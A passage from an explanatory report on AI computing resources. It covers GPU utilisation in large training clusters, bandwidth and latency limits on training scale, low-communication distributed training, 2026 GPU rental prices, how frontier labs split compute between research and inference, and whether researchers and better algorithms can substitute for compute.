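Ordinary practice is much worse. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found that training on a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, when 35 to 50 percent is considered healthy. In a later measurement covering 54.8 million GPU-hours, which NVIDIA published in December 2026, general language-model training averaged 17.2 percent and the best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady pretraining on NVIDIA's recent B300 chips,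 or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts.

Published figures can also be wrong, because someone has to work out the necessary FLOP by hand. Pedersen and colleagues found a 288-GPU job with a reported figure of 54 percent, which seemed to be among the best in NVIDIA's clusters. The chips' own counters showed 26 percent. The training software had calculated the higher figure with a formula that didn't fit the model's design.

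The lowest figure for a frontier developer comes from xAI. The Information, a technology news site, reported from an internal memo that xAI was getting about 11 percent of the potential computing output from around 500,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* relays one explanation from the investment bank Mirae Asset. xAI's Colossus 1 cluster combined about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. When all the chips have to finish a step together, the faster ones sit idle until the slower ones are done. But the 11 percent figure covered more GPUs than Colossus 1 contained, so mixing chips may explain only part of the low utilization.

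Raising utilisation from 11 to 40 percent would give a company as much useful compute as having about 3.6 times as many chips. A developer that is short of compute at 11 percent utilisation may be limited more by a lack of engineers who can make the cluster work. CSET similarly wrote in 2022 that coordinating so many processors takes significant technical expertise.

### Did traffic stop the growth of clusters?

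CSET called managing the data traffic between processors "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. It noted that some experts doubted whether developers could split transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, among many more chips than they were already using.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put Colossus 1 at roughly 230,000 GPUs in September 2025, about 50 times as many as Megatron-Turing used. They described it as the largest operational cluster that worked as a single unit, excluding Google, which trains across several data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the successor to Colossus 1 had the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, though several companies share it and no single training run is known to use it all.

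A cluster's size doesn't show how much work it does, since xAI's utilisation was 11 percent. But the training runs for PaLM and Llama 3.1 stayed near 40 percent on thousands of chips, so the losses at that scale were manageable. Moving data between processors has made clusters more expensive to expand and more dependent on good engineering, but they have kept growing.

### Where a limit is still expected

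Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked in 2024 how much further this could go. A direct test would take millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model of training and used a program to search for the best way to divide each run across GPUs. They assumed that a run must finish within three months and that developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute well. They counted utilisation as falling once it dropped below 80 percent of what one GPU can sustain alone.

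The table compares their thresholds with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The costs assume H100s at $2 per GPU-hour and 30 percent utilisation.

| Threshold | Size of run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation starts to fall, with ordinary links between H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 | 40 | $37 billion |
| Utilisation starts to fall, with the fastest links available in 2024 | about 10^30 | 2,000 | $1.9 trillion |
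| No run can finish in three months | about 2 × 10^31 | 40,000 | $37 trillion |

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, sets the first threshold. As a training run grows, developers have to divide it among more chips, so each chip does a smaller piece of every multiplication. The computation per chip shrinks faster than the data it has to exchange, so bandwidth eventually limits training speed. Past that threshold, adding chips still makes training faster, but each additional chip helps less.

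The last threshold is a hard limit, beyond which adding chips doesn't help at all. It comes from latency, the minimum delay for any operation or message, however little data it involves. Some parts of training have to happen in order, because each layer needs the output of the one before and each step needs the parameters from the previous step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks of layers, which requires 400 matrix multiplications in sequence per step, each taking at least 9 millionths of a second. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second, which allows about 2.2 billion steps in three months. At four million tokens per step, the model can be trained on at most 9 × 10^15 tokens, enough for about 440 trillion parameters. The threshold is therefore about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, the computation needed to train a model of that size on that much text.

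These estimates are rough. The achievable size of a training run depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a batch ten times larger would allow a run a hundred times larger. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported growth closer to the cube root. At that rate, the point at which utilisation starts to fall moves from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, far beyond any affordable run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this optimistic and said there was very little research on the question.

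Better hardware helps less. If every chip in a cluster had links as fast as those inside a server, utilisation would stay high up to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Also cutting all delays to a tenth would raise that limit to 5 × 10^31. But the model ignores broken chips, which become a serious problem in very large clusters.

Money and chip supply will probably limit training runs before latency does. At current prices, a run at the hard limit set by latency would cost more than a year's output of the US economy. The bandwidth threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is closer, but a three-month run of that size would still need more than six million H100s at 40 percent utilisation, over a third of the world's AI compute by Stanford HAI's 2026 figure. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, runs would reach that threshold in late 2027, but no known run has yet used more compute than Grok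 4.

### Training across distant sites

Power shortages give developers a reason to spread a training run over several data centres, but the links between sites are slower and have longer delays than those within one. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, ran into such delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than ten miles away. SpaceX later rented the site to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware expected Anthropic to use it for inference, which needs fewer chips working in sync than training does.

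Google researchers developed DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) to train models with much less traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the difference between its new parameters and the old ones. The system averages these differences and treats the average as a gradient to update a shared model. Every site then continues training from that model. If the sites synchronise every 100 steps, traffic falls to about a hundredth. In the worked example, the GPUs on the slow network would calculate for 86 seconds and then exchange results for 22 seconds, so they would be busy about 80 percent of the time instead of 4 percent.

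The copies could drift apart and make the final model worse, but this hasn't happened in tests so far. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted formulas to predict how well DiLoCo would work in larger models. In many cases, the formulas predicted slightly better results than ordinary training on the same amount of text, and experiments confirmed this with less than a hundredth of the traffic. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that tests had reached models with 10 billion parameters, but few tests had checked how the models performed on practical tasks after further training.

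The original method still made every site wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each site sends small parts of its model while it keeps training, and after a short wait a central program combines whatever has arrived. Models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as models that Google trained in the usual way, and further training worked normally. The method also worked on a mix of two TPU generations; a similar mix caused trouble at Colossus 1. Waiting for every group of chips kept the cluster only 84 percent productive, while the new method avoided that lost productivity and gave similar results.

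It also handles failures better. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or about one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. With ordinary training, the cluster was productive 27 percent of the time, or 58 percent if training could continue without the broken machines. Splitting the cluster into eight independent groups raised this to 88 percent. The experiments themselves ran on only about a thousand chips.

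The largest practical test trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the training used connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can provide, and finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. Frontier models are far larger. Google may already use similar methods for them, but it hasn't published results at that scale.

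Infrequent synchronisation mainly eases the bandwidth problem, while latency still limits how quickly each site can complete a step. Adding sites lets the system process more text in the same number of consecutive steps, much as a larger batch does. This could raise the hard limit if the copies of the model still combined well as their number grew. Google's main experiments used eight copies.

### Small clusters

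Most academic experiments fit on one server, where the links are fast enough that these problems hardly arise. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of five Romanian language models that its developers pretrained on four H100s. The project took 5,682 GPU-hours, or about $11,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Its total operations imply an average utilisation of about 45 percent, which is higher than in most of NVIDIA's own training jobs. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, used the chips poorly for a different reason. Each step involved so little arithmetic that fixed delays, such as starting each operation, took up much of the time.

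Researchers who need more than one server can still train efficiently on a machine designed for the purpose. The University of Bonn's Marvin cluster connects its servers with 200-gigabit links. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a Portuguese language-model project, found that training a 7-billion-parameter model there sped up almost in proportion to the number of servers. In the largest test, each A100 still did 144 teraFLOPS, about 46 percent of its top speed. But fast links don't guarantee this efficiency. Training for the Turkish legal models in *Mecellem Models* (2026) averaged only 16 to 19 percent of top speed on 400 H100s of the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum 5, which also has a fast network.

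A university group whose servers share an ordinary 10-gigabit network runs into this problem as soon as it adds a second server. When two servers with eight H100s each train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the GPUs in each server first add up their gradients over the fast internal links, so only 14 GB has to cross the network in each direction. That transfer takes 11 seconds of a step that lasts about 12. One server alone could process the same amount of text in 1.7 seconds, so adding the second makes training about seven times slower. With a 400-gigabit link, the second server would make training 1.5 to 2 times faster.

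Academics complain about slow links between servers for this reason, and cloud companies can charge more per GPU-hour for large, well-connected clusters. The group could still run a separate experiment on its second server, since the two servers wouldn't need to exchange data. Researchers who compare many small models can therefore make nearly full use of poorly connected GPUs, but those who want to train one large model may be unable to do so even if they own enough chips.

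## Chip rental prices and how AI companies use their chips

Frontier developers, startups and university groups often rent from the same cloud companies, so rental prices are a rough monthly measure of how scarce GPUs are. Prices rose steeply for most of 2026, but some fell in November. Company accounts are rarer, but they show more directly how much compute goes to research.

### What a rental price can show

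A rising rental price shows that demand exceeded supply at the old price, but not who wants the extra GPUs. Suppose a cloud company rents 600 GPUs to researchers and 400 to chatbot operators at $2 per GPU-hour. Chatbots become more popular, and the company raises its price to $3. The operators now rent 600 GPUs, and the researchers can afford only 400, even though their demand hasn't changed. If the researchers had wanted more GPUs instead, the price might also have risen to $3, but they would have ended up with more GPUs.

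Supply problems can also push prices up. In early 2026, memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices sharply and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

A shortage can also get worse while the listed price stays the same. Cloud companies seldom change the price of on-demand GPUs, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, so the GPUs sell out when demand grows. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 in January 2026 and as sold out from February to April. The firm's combined H100 index stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March, while the price of one-year contracts rose by about a third.

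Most rentals by value are contracts like these. Smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years. The largest developers sign for four or five years, take tens of thousands of GPUs at a time, and negotiate prices privately.

### The rise and the November fall

One-year H100 contracts cost around $3 per GPU-hour in 2023 and $1.70 in October 2025. The price rose to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling as NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips became available. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s that spring, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs, so it sees real deals but also benefits when customers worry about shortages.

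Prices kept rising through the summer. 赵 reports in *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by an average of 29 percent in May and by about another 20 percent on 1 October. The October increase took its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 and its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50. By October, prices had reportedly risen since January by about 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100.

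Much of the new demand seems to have come from people using AI products. SemiAnalysis points to programs that write software or carry out other long tasks, and to image and video generation. Epoch AI estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to process them was growing three- to fourfold. But newly funded AI laboratories were also looking for GPUs, presumably in part for research.

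The size of the increase depends heavily on the index. Digital Citizen, a technology site, put the B200's rental price at just under $5 in January. *How Large is the AI Circle?*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz, gives a price of $8.77 on 20 October, and an earlier Tunguz post gives $2.31 in early March. Both use figures from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rental deals. The rise to October is about 75 percent from Digital Citizen's January price and 280 percent from Ornn's March price.

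Prices for the same chip in the same month also vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised prices. Nebius was asking $4.50. An advertised price is closer to what a new customer without a contract would pay.

Signs of falling rental prices appeared in late November. According to a SemiAnalysis client report described by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12 per GPU-hour, roughly what its largest customers were paying. Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, which SpaceX was offering to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23 percent below the market price. Ornn's price for the B300 had fallen 24 percent since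 mid-October, and its prices for the H200 and B200 had fallen 16 and 9 percent since early November.

Some startups also had more GPUs than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who arrange these rentals. Subletting doesn't prove a glut, though. SemiAnalysis had heard of companies subletting parts of their clusters in the spring, when GPUs were hardest to find.

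In December, SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 had fallen 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. It attributed this to new supply rather than weaker demand, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026, nearly all new chips had gone into five-year contracts, which left few for anyone who wanted a shorter one. Several large blocks of capacity were now coming onto the market:

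- NVIDIA and a group of smaller cloud companies were adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
- SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts and planned to rent some of it out on short contracts.
- New US export rules had freed about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting.

Buyers could now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and bargain over the price.

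The fall was uneven. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, still above Ornn's October price. H100 and H200 prices also rose that week.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded to the December figures by saying that there were now two markets. He said large clusters with fast links were still getting more expensive, and prices were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs that didn't need fast networks. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that he had said much the same a week earlier. His claim is plausible because large training runs need fast links, and few sites can offer them at that scale.

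But Musk has an interest in people believing it, since SpaceX rents out large clusters. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter and was due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month. Musk says Anthropic will very probably want much more capacity, but an Anthropic executive told analysts that the agreement would not continue past mid-2027.

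The 50,000 H200s equal about 4 percent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so the company could return them and still be short of chips.

### What the prices mean for a university group

A month has about 730 hours, so renting four GPUs for a month uses 2,920 GPU-hours, and 64 GPUs use 46,720. In the table, the January H100 price is the middle of SemiAnalysis's on-demand range, and the October price is the advertised median. The B200 prices come from Digital Citizen for January and Ornn for October. For December, the table uses EconoTimes's B200 price from 28 November.

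| Chip and date | Price per GPU-hour | 4 GPUs for a month | 64 GPUs for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, January | $2.60 | $7,600 | $121,000 |
| H100, October | $3.53 | $10,300 | $165,000 |
| B200, January | $5.00 | $14,600 | $234,000 |
| B200, October | $8.77 | $25,600 | $410,000 |
| B200, start of December | $9.52 | $27,800 | $445,000 |

Between January and October, the monthly cost of renting four H100s rose by about $2,700, which many groups could cover from a grant, while the cost of renting 64 rose by more than $43,000. A $100,000 grant bought about 38,500 H100-hours in January and 28,300 in October, roughly a quarter less. Universities that get discounts pay less, but a grant budgeted at the old prices still buys fewer hours than planned.

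The price rise also changed which chip was better value. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as an H100. In January it cost about 1.9 times as much, so it was cheaper for the same amount of work if both chips were equally well used. By October it cost about 2.5 times as much, which made the H100 cheaper.

Groups that can work with older chips avoided much of the price increase. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices from 75 providers. The median price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100 and A100, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for chips from before 2020 it fell. The providers in the sample change from month to month, so small differences may not mean much.

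These costs apply only if a group can find GPUs to rent. In spring 2026, on-demand H100s had sold out, and some large providers had stopped renting out single servers. A group with money for four GPUs might have had to wait, even though Epoch AI treats small rentals as immediate in its lead-time estimates. If Musk is right about small clusters, the November fall should help such groups, because hardly any university rents 5,000 GPUs.

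### How much research compute goes to experiments

Rental prices reflect demand for chips for every use, not just research. Denain and Wu looked at research separately by comparing what three companies spent on research compute with the cost of training their released models. Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent over one-year periods ending in 2025. All three companies spent the rest on experiments and other research.

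The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute and $500 million on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending, $141 million and $216 million respectively, when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with models released one quarter later, since training happens before release. They then converted each model's estimated FLOP to dollars, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and a range of utilisation rates. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the result could vary.

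MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share for final runs falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 24 percent. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only compute from outside suppliers. If Z.ai also did research on its own machines, final runs made up an even smaller share than estimated.

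Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share of research compute for final training runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Final runs took a minority of research compute at all three, so a developer can be short of compute for research even if the largest training runs stop growing.

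### How much compute the frontier developers use

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute five frontier developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
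| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using NVIDIA's sales of each chip model and the power each model needs. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first estimate.

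For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. OpenAI had a reason to understate its competitor's capacity, but the figure may be too high. It is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. That gap could also mean that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

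Compute use is harder to estimate for the frontier labs at Google and Meta because the companies own far more chips than those labs use. Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its own to choose which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes as a first guess that each lab gets about half of its parent company's compute.

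Epoch AI concludes that the five companies together probably used under half of the world's AI compute, but this depends partly on how long new chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The five estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of 16 million or 51 percent of 12 million, so the share was likely, but not certainly, under half. Smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and models for fields such as biology and robotics use much of the rest.

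OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research (including training) and inference in 2025. If the other four developers did the same, frontier research used about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Rental prices therefore depend mostly on demand for uses other than frontier research.

### Compute and staff in company budgets

Epoch AI also compared spending on compute and people at the three companies with enough data. The table gives each item as a share of total expenses in 2025.

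| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included with staff | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much. These figures come from the companies' public financial documents and include pay in shares. Anthropic's figures are less reliable because they rest on The Information's report of the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025, and because Epoch AI worked out inference spending from a reported profit margin.

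A company can spend a large share of its budget on compute without compute being the bottleneck. If it can freely buy both chips and labour, it should keep moving money to whichever helps more, until an extra dollar helps equally in either place. That balance might mean spending three times as much on chips as on people. Compute becomes the bottleneck when the company can't get more at the price it is willing to pay, or has to wait for it. Even companies with plenty of money had this problem in spring 2026.

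### Choosing between research and customers

When a developer can't get enough chips, its managers have to decide whether researchers or customers go without. OpenAI gave a smaller share of its compute to research in 2025 than in 2024, but its total compute more than quadrupled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Half of the 2025 total is more than twice the entire 2024 total, so OpenAI's researchers almost certainly had far more compute than before.

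Musk said in December that SpaceX wanted to rent GPUs to run its Grok model for users, so that it could train on all the Colossus 2 capacity it hadn't rented to others, 凤凰网 reports. Serving Grok's users was evidently taking chips that SpaceX wanted for training. Musk would accept only GB300s that were already running.

Yet SpaceX was also renting many chips to Anthropic and Google. Within the limits of its contracts, it could have given those chips to its own researchers, but it preferred the income. Its training software may also have been unable to use them well, given the 11 percent utilisation reported at xAI.

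Shortages can affect one research team more than another. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control highly capable AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. His account is evidence about OpenAI's priorities as much as about how many chips it had.

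### Does heavy spending show need?

The simplest argument that compute limits frontier research is that AI companies spend so much on it. They are risking their own money or their investors', and they could spend it on hiring more people instead. Most of their research compute goes to experiments, which they would presumably cut if the results weren't worth the cost.

But companies also buy compute to compete for customers. OpenAI uses around half of its compute to serve users directly. Some of the research half may also go toward keeping customers, because a company whose competitor releases a better model every few months may have to run more experiments, whether or not they are the best way to advance the field. Chip contracts can last up to five years, so they also reflect what managers expected when they signed, and some of the startups now subletting GPUs seem to have expected too much.

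MiniMax and Z.ai help separate these explanations because they had few paying customers. MiniMax spent about $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025 and earned $53 million in revenue. Z.ai spent $183 million in half a year and earned $27 million. Serving existing customers can't explain these budgets, although the hope of winning customers later could.

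## Whether talent and better algorithms can replace computing power

MiniMax and Z.ai spent far more on research compute than on staff, but that doesn't show how much progress they would have lost by buying fewer chips and hiring more people. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a laboratory can make up for a lack of chips with good researchers, but if it is low, the extra researchers will mostly be waiting for GPUs.

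### The elasticity of substitution

A standard formula for research output is:

output = (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity is σ (sigma), and a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Labour means any thinking work, whether by people or AI systems. When σ is 1, the formula becomes compute^a × labour^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

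Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, and a laboratory multiplies its labour by ten without adding chips. If σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1), output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. It can never pass 2, because even unlimited labour only reduces the second term to zero. If σ is 2, output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3, and adding more labour can raise it without limit.

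| Labour multiplied by | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

σ hardly matters for small changes. A laboratory that doubles its staff gets between 1.3 and 1.5 times the output in all three cases, so ordinary hiring reveals little about the elasticity. The results differ clearly only when one input grows much more than the other. A low σ limits the gain from adding either input alone, so a laboratory with plenty of chips and few researchers would also gain little from more chips.

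### Estimates from company data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to find out whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on the fact that computation became much cheaper over this period while researchers' pay rose. A company that can easily swap one for the other should respond by using much more compute per employee. The first version of their equation is:

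ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gave an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. At that value, a company whose wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute will use about 28 percent more compute per employee.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may have to test ideas for improving a large model on models of nearly the same size, so each experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow. If training runs grow fivefold in a year and a given amount of computation gets 1.3 times cheaper, a full-scale experiment costs nearly four times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore added the size of each company's training runs to the equation, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but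 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The two versions give different results because they imply opposite price trends. Raw compute became cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could substitute for staff. The share spent on frontier experiments also grew, even though these became more expensive relative to staff, as it would if companies had no good alternative.

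Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right, and the data are too weak to decide. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Changes in the true ratio over time would affect their estimate of σ, though an error that was the same every year wouldn't. Denain and Wu's later estimate suggests that OpenAI's other research in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, so the assumed ratio may be far off.

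The assumption is especially damaging in the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the same number appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. The estimate of σ then depends only on how the number of staff changed, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from salespeople.

The first estimate is also less stable than the second. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies complements rather than substitutes. Every check of the second estimate gave a value near or below zero.

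Later writers have mostly avoided the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute holds back progress, but leaves it out of its own model. Other recent calculations assume that σ is 1, halfway between the two camps.

### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a gain in efficiency of about 1.7-fold a year. They noted that such gains multiply with improvements in hardware. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic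 efficiency grows about threefold a year, compared with 1.3-fold for the computation a dollar buys.

The most recent estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Models from different years are hard to compare because old tests become too easy for new models, and new tests are too hard for old ones. To put the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, and assumed that a model's result depends on the gap between the two. They fitted these scores to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, then estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same capability.

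A single capability score is a simplification, since some models are better at code and others at images. The estimate also depends on knowing how much compute each model used. If outsiders have overestimated that compute more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than the estimated sixfold.

At a sixfold improvement each year, a developer could match the $1.9 million training run from the earlier example for about $310,000 after one year and about $52,000 after two, even if chips got no cheaper. An academic who can't afford an experiment today may be able to afford it in two years.

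Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. In the same post, he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because researchers need compute to find out which algorithms work.

Some of what counts as algorithmic progress is really better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newest data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest designs by a factor of 3.7. People who collect and filter text can therefore save compute too, perhaps more than people who design models. The study used small models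 and fairly easy tests, and covered only pretraining.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year, which is far below sixfold. Public methods may lag behind what companies use privately, and Patel and Han did not test reinforcement learning. Their largest runs also used only 10^19 FLOP, about nine hours on one H100, and some improvements do little at that size.

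In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models. They could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total for the period at 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute used.

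This could make large experiments necessary. A group with four GPUs may test a good idea on a small model, see no benefit, and drop it. But Google's researchers trained the original transformer models in 2017 on a single server with eight GPUs, and the design's greatest benefits appeared later, when others built much larger versions. Researchers may need a lot of compute to measure or exploit an idea, but not to find it. Whitfill and Wu's second version also depends on how well small experiments predict results at full scale. A laboratory that can make such predictions from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand of them with the compute of one full-scale experiment, although a fixed advantage of this kind would not change their estimate of σ.

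Scale also affects the progress that companies measure in their own algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if it trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms could match that model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the 3.3-fold gain came from using the new algorithms on a larger run.

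Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice because companies probably compare models only a few months apart, before training runs have grown much. Over a decade, the bias could be very large. Davidson asks companies to publish the second kind of measurement, since outsiders can't work it out from released models.

### Why greater efficiency can raise demand

An efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for each experiment but may make more experiments worth running. Suppose a laboratory's experiments take 100 GPU-hours and cost $200 each, and ten are worth running at that price, so it uses 1,000 GPU-hours. Better software then halves the requirements to 50 GPU-hours and $100 per experiment. If 15 experiments are worth running at the new price, the laboratory needs only 750 GPU-hours, and its shortage eases. If 30 are worth running, it needs 1,500, and the shortage gets worse. Economists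 call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

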